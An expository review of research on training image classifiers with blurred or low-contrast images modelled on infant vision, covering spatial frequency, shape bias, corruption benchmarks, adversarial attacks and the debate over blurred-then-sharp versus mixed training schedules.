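# Low visual acuity and contrast limits during training as inductive biases for robust image classifiers

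## Acuity, contrast and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category such as "dog" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. Researchers often take those examples from ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The photographs are mostly sharp, with full colour and contrast. A newborn, by contrast, can make out only large, high-contrast shapes, and fine detail becomes visible over months and years. People also end up with more robust vision than classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, point out that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people in the way they confuse classifiers.

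Several research groups have asked whether these two facts are connected. They blur the training images, remove weak contrast or colour, or build similar limits into the network, and then measure how well the classifier performs on corrupted images. Any improvement might come from the infant-like order, with poor images first and good ones later, or merely from including degraded images somewhere in the training data.

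### Images as sums of waves

Any grey image is a sum of gratings, which are patterns of light and dark stripes that shade smoothly into one another. Each grating has an orientation, a position, an amplitude (how far its brightness swings) and a spatial frequency (the number of light-dark cycles per pixel). A frequency of 0.1 means one cycle every ten pixels. The highest possible frequency along a row of pixels is 0.5, where light and dark pixels alternate. A colour image is three such sums, for red, green and blue. Low frequencies carry the coarse layout of a scene, while high frequencies carry fur, print and the sharpness of edges.

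Gaussian blur replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation, sigma (σ), gives the width of the blur in pixels. The effect on the gratings is simple. Blur leaves their orientations and positions alone and multiplies the amplitude at frequency f by

exp(−2π²σ²f²).

With σ = 2, the exponent is −0.79 at f = 0.1, which leaves about 45% of the amplitude, and −4.93 at f = 0.25, which leaves less than 1%.

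| Amplitude that survives | f = 0.05 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 95% | 82% | 29% |
| σ = 2 | 82% | 45% | 0.7% |
| σ = 4 | 45% | 4% | practically 0 |

σ and f enter the formula only as a product, so doubling the blur halves the frequency at which a given loss occurs. The decline is steep but has no sharp cut-off.

A value of σ also means little without the image size. Blurring halves the amplitude at a frequency of roughly 0.19/σ cycles per pixel, or 0.047 for σ = 4. That is about ten cycles across an image 224 pixels wide, a common size for ImageNet, and many objects remain recognisable. In an image 32 pixels wide, it is only one and a half cycles, so very little detail is left.

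### Two limits on what a viewer can see

Visual acuity is the finest detail a viewer can resolve, or equivalently the highest spatial frequency they can see. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida, 2023) treats Gaussian blur as an approximation to low acuity, as do most experiments in this field.

Contrast sensitivity measures how faint a pattern a viewer can detect. An experimenter shows the viewer a grating of one frequency and lowers its contrast until the viewer can no longer detect it. Sensitivity is the reciprocal of that threshold, so a viewer who needs 2% contrast has a sensitivity of 50. Repeating the measurement at many frequencies gives the contrast sensitivity function (CSF), which *The Contrast Sensitivity Function* (Hou, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes as the boundary between visible and invisible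 patterns. The curve is shaped like an upside-down U because people are most sensitive at intermediate frequencies. Acuity is the point at its high-frequency end, where even a grating of full contrast is barely detectable.

Blur weakens all gratings of the same frequency by the same proportion, while a contrast limit removes only the weak ones. For example, a blur of σ = 2 reduces two gratings at f = 0.1, with amplitudes of 40 and 2 grey levels, to about 18 and 0.9. A contrast limit that deletes everything weaker than 5 grey levels leaves the first grating unchanged and removes the second. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difference matters for recognition, because strong low-frequency components mostly carry an object's overall structure while weak ones carry little beyond uniform texture.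 If so, blur alone is an incomplete imitation of infant vision, because it lacks the contrast limit, which is the more useful part.

### How infant vision matures

Experimenters measure newborns' acuity by showing them stripes, which they prefer to plain grey, and narrowing the stripes until the preference disappears. Maurer's *Visual Development* reports that newborns respond only to stripes about 40 times as large as the adult limit. Maurer's *Critical Periods Reexamined* gives a factor of 60, so the factor is reliable only as an order of magnitude. Acuity then improves about eightfold in six months, to 20/100 on an eye chart, and gradually reaches adult level over the next six or seven years. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr, 2023) cites studies that find near-adult acuity between six and twelve months, which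 is hard to reconcile with 20/100 at six months. Anyone who bases a training schedule on human development has to choose between such figures.

Contrast sensitivity starts out even further from the adult level. Maurer reports that newborns need more than 100 times as much contrast as adults, even for large stripes. Brown and Lindsey (2009), in *Contrast Insensitivity*, report that three-month-olds are 50 times less sensitive than adults. Peak sensitivity rises about tenfold in the first year, according to Dekker, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the spatial contrast sensitivity function (CSF) during childhood*.

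The steep improvement in contrast sensitivity during the first year is much better established than the later gains, which are disputed. Maurer estimates that contrast sensitivity reaches adult level at around age seven. The review *Postnatal Development of Visual Cortical Function in the Mammalian Brain* gives a range of 8 to 19 years, later than the 5 to 15 years it gives for acuity. Dekker and colleagues pooled 1,928 published curves and added measurements of 98 children and 50 adults. They found that sensitivity roughly doubles between ages 4 and 18, with 90% of the change complete by 12. But they concluded that lapses of attention and other non-visual factors could explain at least half of this late gain, and possibly all of it.

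Colour vision develops on its own schedule. Maule, Skelton and Franklin (2023), in *The Development of Color Perception and Cognition*, report that three-cone colour vision emerges at two or three months of age. Sensitivity to faint colours keeps improving into adolescence, with the weakest colour a person can tell from grey roughly halving in strength each time age doubles.

None of this shows that poor early vision is useful. The most suggestive evidence comes from children born with dense cataracts in both eyes. Maurer reports that those who had surgery in infancy caught up in acuity by their first birthday, yet had deficits in acuity and contrast sensitivity as adults, even when they were treated before two months of age. Early visual input seems to prepare the visual system for later refinement. However, these infants had missed all patterned vision, of which blurry vision was only a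 part. Experiments on networks can isolate the effect of blur, because a researcher can train the same network on the same pictures with and without it.

### Inductive bias, texture and shape

Many rules would sort the same set of labelled photographs correctly. An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to some of these rules rather than others that fit equally well. It can come from the network's architecture or the training procedure. Blurring the training images is technically a change to the data, but it works in a similar way, because a rule that depends on fine detail no longer fits and the network has to learn a different one.

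Sharp training images are a concern because fine, local detail is nearly enough to classify them. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small learned filters. Their standard network was ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN that recurs throughout this literature. On ImageNet, its five highest-ranked guesses included the correct label 92.9% of the time. This fell to 86.4% for a modified version that could not combine information beyond patches of 33 × 33 pixels, and to 70.0% for one limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels. A network can therefore reach most of this accuracy without representing an object's outline, and ordinary training gives it little reward for learning to do so.

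To find out which kind of information decides the answer, Geirhos and colleagues built 1,280 cue-conflict images. An algorithm for style transfer repainted the shape of one object in the texture of another, for instance a cat with elephant skin. The shape bias is

answers matching the shape / (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. The architecture did not cause this gap, since ResNet-50 reached 81% after training on a version of ImageNet that replaced the texture of every photograph with the style of a random painting. The measure excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a network can have a high shape bias and still misclassify most of the images.

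Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the diagnosis of texture bias in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the cue-conflict images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, that the "texture" contains bits of shape and colour, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons. They instead suppressed one kind of information at a time. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture but spared edges, and 83% when they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. With a 6 × 6 grid it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. A more modern training recipe raised the 6 × 6 result from 28% to 62%.

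Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that a drop in accuracy reflects both how much the network relied on the affected information and how much damage the operation did. To compare operations at equal damage, they represented images by fixed, hand-designed features and computed J, the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them. Their index of damage is 1 − J(altered)/J(clean). At equal values of the index, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under Gaussian blur, which suppresses texture, than under a warping that disrupts shape, which again suggests that the networks relied more on texture than on shape.

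That result depends on how well hand-designed features capture damage to a category, and Gaussian blur removes shape information as well as texture. Burgert and colleagues found that a blur of σ = 2 cut their texture score to 0.35 of its original value and their shape score to 0.66. The dispute over names may not matter much here, because both groups describe conventionally trained CNNs as relying heavily on local information, much of which blur removes.

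### Common corruptions and the two averages

The usual test of robustness to ordinary image damage is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images. The types fall into four families: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type comes at five severities, making 75 test conditions.

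Two ways of averaging the results are in circulation, and *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) sets them side by side. Write E(c,s) for the share of images a network gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The plain average is

(1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s E(c,s).

The mean corruption error (mCE), as Hendrycks and Dietterich defined it, first divides the errors for each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older and weaker CNN:

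mCE = (1/15) Σ_c [ Σ_s E(c,s) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(c,s) ].

Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. If a network gets 60% of foggy images wrong and AlexNet gets 80% wrong, fog contributes 60 to the plain average and 75 to the normalised score. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7. Some papers also call the plain average "mCE", so two mCE figures are comparable only if they use the same formula.

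Higher accuracy on clean images improves a network's score in both versions, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative score, which subtracts the clean error before dividing. By that measure, robustness barely improved from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images largely because they made fewer errors on all images.

Under the benchmark's rules, researchers should test on these corruptions but not train on them, because the aim is to measure how a network handles corruptions it has not seen before. Gaussian blur is not one of the 15 types, but defocus blur closely resembles it. If a network trained on blurred images improves on the blur corruptions, that is therefore weaker evidence of robustness to unseen corruptions than an improvement on noise or fog.

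### Adversarial perturbations

Corruptions do not depend on the classifier, whereas an adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a particular classifier err. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of corruptions, and adversarial robustness as the worst accuracy that any perturbation within a small size limit can produce.

The budget is written as epsilon (ε). Under the most common convention, no colour value of any pixel may change by more than ε. If colour values are scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 4/255 allows each value to change by up to four of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, which people rarely notice. Another convention limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 gives a Euclidean length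 of about 6.1, so interpreting an ε requires knowing which convention applies.

The attacks in this literature mostly use the gradient of the loss, L, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability. The gradient with respect to the image x shows how to alter each pixel value to raise the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size:

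x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step that moves every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down. The fast gradient method (FGM) also takes one step, but along the gradient itself, scaled to Euclidean length ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. It recomputes the gradient after each one and, whenever the total change exceeds ε, moves the image back to the nearest point within ε of the original. PGD usually finds more damaging perturbations than FGSM at the same ε, so a defence evaluated only with FGSM has faced the weaker test. Accuracy under PGD is still only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack may exist.

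These attacks are "white-box", meaning the attacker needs access to the network's internals. Lu and colleagues also report "black-box attacks" that consist of random Gaussian, uniform or impulse noise. This noise is not optimized to fool the classifier, so these tests are closer to the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C.

### Why a gain on one test need not carry over

A network can improve on one of these tests while staying the same or getting worse on another. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on painted textures beat the ordinary one on nearly every distortion they tried, but did worse on blurred images. They suspect that the paintings had added too many high frequencies to the training set. Yoshihara and colleagues found that a network trained on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures handled blur about as well as people do, but its shape bias rose only slightly. Changing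 the training images protects a network against distortions that preserve the information it has learned to use, and different distortions preserve different information.

Shape bias is not a sufficient measure either. Lu and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on images with painted textures and tested it on pictures of scenes whose elements together form a hidden shape. It identified the shape in 14.32% of cases, compared with 8.71% for the ordinary network, a small gain for a model with one of the highest shape-bias scores. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work in which stylised images improved robustness independently of shape bias.

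A defence can also improve average-case robustness without providing worst-case robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already learned to bypass, still made predictions considerably steadier under common perturbations such as slight noise, tilting and changes of brightness.

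## Blurred images first, sharp images later: the face-recognition experiment and the dispute over it

The idea of showing a network blurred images before sharp ones came from research on children born with cataracts. Many of them see fine detail well after surgery but have lasting trouble with faces. *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence of blurry to clear* (Jang and Tong, 2021) summarises studies of patients who had surgery at 2 to 12 months of age. Years later, these patients could notice a change to a single facial feature but were severely impaired at noticing a change in the configuration of a face, such as the distance between the eyes. The standard explanation is that infants have to see faces during an early critical period, and that later experience cannot make up for missing it.

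Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed instead that the children had trouble with faces because they had skipped the blurry vision of newborns. A child who gains sight through surgery starts with much sharper vision than a newborn. They suggested that blurry vision helps newborns because, without fine detail, the brain has to combine information over larger areas of the image, as it must to judge the configuration of a face.

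This explanation fits late surgery better than early surgery. The National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018) describes patients whose acuity improved immediately after surgery later in childhood. But Maurer's infant patients did not catch up with other children in acuity until their first birthday, so they went through a blurry stage too. Jang and Tong write that artificial lenses fully corrected the acuity of the patients treated in infancy, but lenses can only correct the eye's focus, and Jang and Tong themselves list an immature retina and immature brain circuits among the causes of infant blur. For children treated in the first year, the standard explanation is therefore at least as plausible.

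### The face network

Vogelsang and colleagues tested their proposal on a CNN that learned to recognise people from photographs of their faces. Katzhendler and Weinshall later rebuilt the experiment and described it in detail in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019). The network was a variant of AlexNet that took 100 × 100 pixel greyscale images. Its training data came from FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. Katzhendler and Weinshall used 43,800 of these, showing 438 people. The blur had a σ of 4 pixels, which halves the amplitude at just under five cycles across the image and makes the faces hard for people to tell apart.

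Training lasted 500 epochs, or passes through the training set. Four schedules differed only in when the network saw which kind of image.

| Schedule | Epochs 1–250 | Epochs 251–500 | Images the trained network recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, then sharp | blurred | sharp | blurred and sharp |
| Sharp only | sharp | sharp | mainly sharp |
| Sharp, then blurred | sharp | blurred | mainly blurred |
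| Blurred only | blurred | blurred | mainly blurred |

Vogelsang and colleagues tested each network on faces with blur ranging from none to σ = 4. The network that had started with blurred images performed best over the whole range. According to the National Eye Institute, the reverse order did poorly and sharp-only training did even worse. The comparison with the reverse order is more informative than the one with sharp-only training, because both networks had seen the same images. The order likely matters because sharp images still contain low frequencies, so a network that ends with them keeps using what it learned from blurred faces. Blurred images contain hardly any high frequencies, so a network that ends with them stops using the fine detail it learned earlier.

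The schedules also changed the network's receptive fields, the areas of the image that influence each unit's response. In the first layer, the architecture limits these to 22 × 22 pixels, but a filter can concentrate its weights on a small part of that window or spread them out. Training on blurred images, even for a fairly short period, led to filters that spread over larger areas, and these stayed large when sharp images followed.

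Pawan Sinha, the senior investigator, warned against treating such networks as stand-ins for the human visual system. He was more confident in the comparison for their first layers, whose responses resemble those of early visual areas in the brain. He also suggested that networks, which were by default trained on sharp images, might recognise images better if they started with degraded ones.

### The objection: order or exposure?

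Katzhendler and Weinshall reproduced the ranking but disputed its interpretation. On sharp faces, the network trained on blurred faces first was less accurate than the one trained only on sharp faces. It was more accurate only when they averaged accuracy over all levels of blur, and most of those levels favour any network trained on blurred faces. The comparison with sharp-only training therefore doesn't separate the effect of the order of the images from the effect of training on blurred images at all.

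To separate them, Katzhendler and Weinshall added a fifth network, which saw a blurred and a sharp copy of every photograph in random order for all 500 epochs. It outperformed the blurred-then-sharp network over the whole range of blur. They then trained two networks on the same mixed images for 500 epochs, but first trained one of them on blurred faces for 250 epochs. The network without this earlier training was more accurate, although it had trained for a third less time. They suspect that blurred images move the network's initial random weights to a bad starting point for later learning.

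Katzhendler and Weinshall also questioned the use of blurred faces to test an adult visual system. Vogelsang and colleagues had reasoned that blur imitates the loss of detail in a distant face. But a distant face is also small, so Katzhendler and Weinshall shrank the test faces to as little as 12% of their width and placed them in the middle of a black frame. The sharp-only network now beat the blurred-then-sharp network at every size.

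Spatial frequency helps explain this result. Suppose a person's identity depends on a pattern with eight cycles across the face. In a face 100 pixels wide, that is 0.08 cycles per pixel. If the face is farther away and only 20 pixels wide, the same pattern has a frequency of 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. Blur removes high frequencies, whereas distance moves the useful information into them. A network with broad, low-frequency filters is therefore well suited to blurred faces but poorly suited to small ones.

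In a further test, one network trained on blurred faces for 250 epochs and then on normal faces for another 250, with each face randomly shrunk half of the time. A second network trained on the normal and shrunken faces for all 500 epochs, and did as well or better at every size. This is weak evidence that blur does harm, because the second network trained for twice as many epochs on the kind of image used in the test. The experiment with mixed images is more convincing, because the network that started with blur had the same training as the other network plus 250 extra epochs.

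The larger receptive fields were not an advantage either. Katzhendler and Weinshall used the responses of a hidden layer in each trained network as input to a linear classifier for a new task. If large receptive fields help a network to integrate a whole face, the features of the blurred-then-sharp network should transfer better. They transferred worse, both to faces of people the network had not seen and to photographs of indoor scenes and flowers. Weaker blur during training narrowed the gap but did not reverse it.

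Katzhendler and Weinshall also made their case in a letter, *Potential upside of high initial visual acuity?* (2019), to the journal that had published the original experiment. The original team replied in the same issue with *Response to Katzhendler and Weinshall* (Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues, 2019), maintaining that degraded vision early in development may be adaptive. They suggested that the progression from low to high resolution may be a compromise between the best possible performance and what is biologically feasible. An infant with an immature retina cannot alternate between blurred and sharp views, even if a random mixture of the two would have advantages.

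This reply defends the hypothesis about infants but abandons most of the practical advice, since someone training a network can mix blurred and sharp images freely and does not need the compromise. Training on blurred images and then sharp ones still gives better accuracy across blur levels than training on sharp images alone or in the reverse order, a narrower result that both sides obtained. Katzhendler and Weinshall claimed only to have shown that these simulations do not support the hypothesis, not to have refuted it for people.

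### Can early blur do lasting harm?

Earlier work gave some support to the suspicion that starting a network on blurred images harms its later learning. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Achille and colleagues trained networks on degraded images, switched to normal images after a chosen number of epochs, and measured the final accuracy. They reduced the resolution of the images instead of applying Gaussian blur, which has a very similar effect. The deficit can be severe. To simulate a cataract, *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) shrinks images from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarges them again, which leaves at most four cycles across the image.

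A network that saw degraded images for too long never fully recovered. Sensitivity to the deficit peaked at around epoch 30, midway through the early phase when the network learns fastest. Blur that began later had little or no effect. The damage was greater in networks with more convolutional layers. A critical period also appeared in a network without convolutions that learned to read handwritten digits at a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). The effect is therefore not simply due to the common practice of lowering the learning rate during training, which leaves a network less able to change later.

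Achille and colleagues also tried other temporary deficits, turning the training images upside down or scrambling the labels, and the networks recovered almost completely. Upside-down images contain the same edges and fine detail as normal ones, so the early layers can still learn useful filters from them, whereas blurred images lack that detail while those layers are forming.

A network can have lower final accuracy and better robustness because researchers measure the two on different images. Suppose that, after training, an ordinary network recognises 90% of sharp images and 10% of strongly blurred ones, while a network that started with blur recognises 85% and 45%. The second network is five points less accurate on sharp images, but its average over the two tests is 65%, compared with 50% for the first. In the face experiment, early blur likewise lowered accuracy on sharp faces and raised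 it on blurred ones.

Both effects may have the same cause. If early blur leaves coarse filters that later training does not fully replace, these filters will help with blurred images but work less well on sharp ones. How long the coarse filters persist turned out to depend on what the network learns to recognise.

### Why faces and objects gave different results

Jang and Tong repeated the face experiment and ran the same kind of schedule on ordinary objects. One AlexNet learned to identify 395 celebrities from FaceScrub, and another learned the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. All images were grey and 224 × 224 pixels. Blur started at σ = 8 and fell to 4, 2, 1 and 0. Each stage lasted 100 epochs for faces and 10 for objects, because ImageNet has about ten times as many pictures per category. Control networks trained on sharp images for the same number of epochs.

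They also tested 20 people on faces and another 20 on objects, showing each picture for a fifth of a second. People still identified more than half of the faces at σ = 12, whereas the network trained on sharp faces already did very poorly at σ = 8. With objects, the network trained on sharp images fell almost to chance at σ = 4, while people remained above chance at σ = 16.

Training on blurred images first and sharp images later closed most of this gap for faces. The network came close to human accuracy and improved even at σ = 12 and 16, which is more blur than it had seen in training. The same procedure barely helped with objects. After the first stage, the object network classified 19.2% of images correctly at σ = 8. After the second stage, with training images at σ = 4, its accuracy at σ = 8 fell to 0.37%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. The same thing happened at each later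 stage, and the finished network was about as vulnerable to blur as the control. VGG-19, a deeper CNN with more capacity, gave essentially the same results for faces and objects, so the object network's loss of accuracy on blurred images was not simply due to AlexNet's smaller capacity.

The filters changed accordingly. Jang and Tong estimated the size of each first-layer receptive field by fitting it with a grating that fades out under a bell curve and measuring the curve's width. The fields stayed large in the face network, but in the object network they shrank until they were no larger than those of the control. Jang and Tong then measured how all five convolutional layers responded to gratings of different frequencies. The face network was tuned to low frequencies by the second stage of training and hardly changed afterwards, while the object network's tuning moved towards higher frequencies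 as the images became sharper.

Their explanation is that the two networks differed in how much they still had to learn. By σ = 4, the face network already recognised nearly all of its training images. It could even recognise sharp faces, though it had not yet been trained on any. Training changes weights in response to errors, so its weights changed little after that. The object network was still making many errors, and each reduction in blur revealed detail that helped to correct them. Learning to use this detail overwrote the weights that had handled stronger blur.

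This early success is possible because much of the information about a face's identity lies at low frequencies. Jang and Tong cite studies in which people recognised faces best from frequencies of around eight cycles per face. If a face fills an image 224 pixels wide, a blur of σ = 4 leaves about two-thirds of the amplitude at that frequency, and σ = 8 leaves about a fifth. The most useful part of the signal is therefore available well before the last stage.

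Jang and Tong tested several other explanations, which all failed. The object photographs contained more high-frequency energy than the faces, so they adjusted the objects to have the same average spectrum as the faces. The network still lost its robustness. Removing all frequencies above 16 cycles per image produced some tolerance of moderate blur but lowered accuracy on sharp objects. Jang and Tong also trained networks on 116 breeds of dog and on 52 species of bird, because faces too require fine distinctions within a single category. The dog network improved somewhat at σ = 2, again with lower accuracy on sharp images, and the bird network did not improve on blurred images at all. Even a network trained only to distinguish animate from inanimate things lost accuracy at each level of blur when training moved on to the next.

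That last result is hard to explain by task difficulty alone, and so is one from Yoshihara and colleagues, who used just 16 broad object categories. They started with blur of σ = 4, lowered σ by one every ten epochs and ended with 20 epochs of sharp images. The finished network handled blur only slightly better than one trained only on sharp images. Having few categories is evidently not enough. The coarse information also has to remain the best basis for the decision once finer detail is available, and this seems to hold for faces more than for most objects.

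Jang and Tong conclude that poor vision in infancy probably does not explain why adults can recognise blurry objects. They point instead to the blur that people see throughout life. Anything much nearer or farther than the point of focus is blurred, vision away from the centre of gaze is coarse, and the eye needs about 200 milliseconds to refocus at a new distance. If they are right, Katzhendler and Weinshall's constant mixture is a better model of human experience than a schedule that permanently removes blur.

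### Increasing the spatial frequency of objects

Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, tried a similar progression when training MobileNet, a compact 28-layer CNN, on ImageNet. They used Butterworth filters, which have a much steeper cut-off than Gaussian blur. Their filters kept 71% of the amplitude at the cut-off frequency and less than 1% at twice that frequency, whereas a Gaussian blur that also kept 71% at the cut-off would keep 25% at twice the frequency.

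The cut-offs were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 cycles per degree of visual angle, chosen to follow the peak of the infant contrast sensitivity function during the first eight months. Avberšek and colleagues assumed that each picture spanned 60 degrees, so these values correspond to 6, 18, 30 and 48 cycles across the image. The filters follow the development of contrast sensitivity only in their cut-offs, because they do not remove faint patterns.

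One network was trained on each set of filtered images in turn, then on unfiltered ones. A second followed the same progression but kept training on images from earlier stages. In its last stage, half of its images were unfiltered and an eighth came from each of the four filtered sets. A third was trained only on unfiltered images and scored 0% on low-pass-filtered test images.

Coarse-to-fine training raised this figure to 32%. It also made the networks more sensitive to the coarse picture in hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. But according to Yoshihara and colleagues' account of the experiment, the order alone did not make object recognition lastingly robust, and blurred images had to stay in the training mix. Avberšek and colleagues found no difference between the networks' internal representations of ordinary, unfiltered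 images, so training had widened the range of images the network could handle without changing how it represented normal ones.

*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) introduces the Visual Acuity Curriculum, which also addresses this forgetting by replaying earlier levels of blur.

### Later tests in networks and infants

Some of the original researchers returned to the question with objects instead of faces. In *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025) asked whether a network would forget less if it became less able to change as training went on, as the brain does with age. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet for 50 epochs with blurred images (σ = 4) and then 50 with sharp ones, and compared this with the reverse order and with training on only one kind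 of image. To imitate the loss of plasticity, they lowered the learning rate halfway through some runs.

Even at a constant learning rate, the network that went from blurred to sharp images performed best overall across the two kinds of test image. This result for objects is more favourable than Jang and Tong's, and it also held for a second architecture, ResNet. Still, the network was far from handling all levels of blur equally well, and the researchers judged its training "likely inferior to mixed training procedures", which they did not include in the comparison. They now largely agree with their critics on the practical question.

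Lowering the learning rate improved accuracy by at most six percentage points, mainly on blurred images, and by less in ResNet. Networks on the other schedules also improved slightly, including those that saw the same kind of image throughout and so had no earlier stage to forget. Part of the improvement must therefore come from the general benefits of a falling learning rate, and only the rest can be due to reduced forgetting.

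Brain imaging can test more directly whether blur shapes infants' vision. Dineen, O'Doherty and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Low Acuity in Infancy on Developing Ventral Visual Stream*, scanned 134 awake infants, aged two or nine months, and 24 adults while they looked at 36 pictures from 12 categories. They also trained six ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, each with a different amount of blur between σ = 0 and σ = 6. For every brain region and network layer, they worked out which pictures produced similar responses, then compared these patterns.

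Networks trained with stronger blur resembled two-month-olds more closely than the older groups in their responses. Blurring the pictures shown to a trained network made little difference, so the resemblance depended on what the network had learned and not merely on the blur in the current image. This is the best evidence so far that low acuity affects how infants represent objects, although it comes from a conference presentation. The study did not test whether low acuity is beneficial. Each network saw a fixed amount of blur throughout its training, never a change from blurred to sharp images, and Dineen and colleagues did not measure whether infants with such representations later recognise faces or objects better.

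## Blurred and sharp images mixed throughout training

Researchers can stop a network from forgetting how to recognise blurred objects by keeping blurred images in the training set until the end. As expected, a network trained this way handles blur well. It would matter more if the network also became more accurate on images with unfamiliar damage, such as noise, or began to classify objects by shape. The two most detailed studies of mixed training reached conflicting conclusions about shape, and only one of them tested noise.

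### How far practice with one distortion carries over

*Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) took VGG-16, a 16-layer CNN already trained on sharp ImageNet photographs, and trained it for three more epochs on various mixtures of sharp and blurred images. The blur imitated defocus by averaging each pixel with its neighbours over a disc, motion by averaging along a straight line, and camera shake by averaging along random curved paths. The table shows how often the network's five highest-ranked predictions included the correct label.

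| Test images | Before extra training | Sharp + defocus (radius 2 to 8) | Sharp + camera shake | Defocus of radius 8 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 16.1% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0% | 87.0% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 28.0% |

Three epochs of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, with almost no loss of accuracy on sharp images. The blurred images must therefore still have contained enough information for the architecture to use. Training on defocus blur also improved accuracy on camera shake, and vice versa, but it slightly lowered accuracy on horizontal motion blur. Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute this to the fact that defocus weakens fine detail in every direction, while horizontal motion weakens it in only one. The last column shows the results of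 training without sharp images.

They also tried sharpening the test images instead of retraining the network. They gave a deblurring algorithm the exact blur applied to each image, which nobody would know in practice. The original network then classified 87.0% of the restored images correctly, about the same as the retrained network did on the blurred ones, but deblurring took four minutes per image.

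Transfer to distortions other than blur looked much less promising. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions, including blur, low contrast, rotation and noise, to sort images into 16 broad categories. Each network far outperformed human observers on the distortion it was trained on, but this training only occasionally improved performance on other distortions and sometimes worsened it. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, even though the two types of noise look similar.

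Training on a variety of images did not make networks robust to a type of noise they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out one of the two types of noise. On the missing type, these networks reached only 11 to 14% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a specialised network.

Not all neural networks fail this way. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes a later comparison of 52 networks with people on 17 sets of altered images. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy, and two exceeded it. Such large datasets presumably contain many imperfect photographs, so these networks may have been trained on more kinds of distortion. For networks trained on ImageNet alone, the 2018 result gave little reason to expect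 that training on blurred images would improve accuracy on images with other distortions.

### Half of the images sharp, half blurred

Yoshihara and colleagues compared four training regimes for an AlexNet with 16 output categories. One network saw only sharp images and another saw only images blurred with σ = 4. For the mixed network, they blurred a random half of every batch with σ = 4. The last network followed their blur-to-sharp schedule. They trained each network for 60 epochs on the same 40,517 photographs and repeated the training from eight sets of random starting weights. For comparison, 170 people classified sharp and filtered versions of the test images online.

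The network trained only on sharp images lost accuracy steeply under strong blur, and the one trained only on blurred images did well only at blur levels near σ = 4. The mixed network stayed accurate from sharp images to blur well beyond its training range, much as people did. To check whether poor training settings had limited the blur-to-sharp schedule, Yoshihara and colleagues varied the learning rate and extended training to as many as 120 epochs, but no version classified blurred images significantly better than the original.

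They suggest that replaying earlier images would prevent the forgetting and make the schedule resemble mixed training. Training on a constant mixture of blurred and sharp images is therefore the natural control for the Visual Acuity Curriculum in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*.

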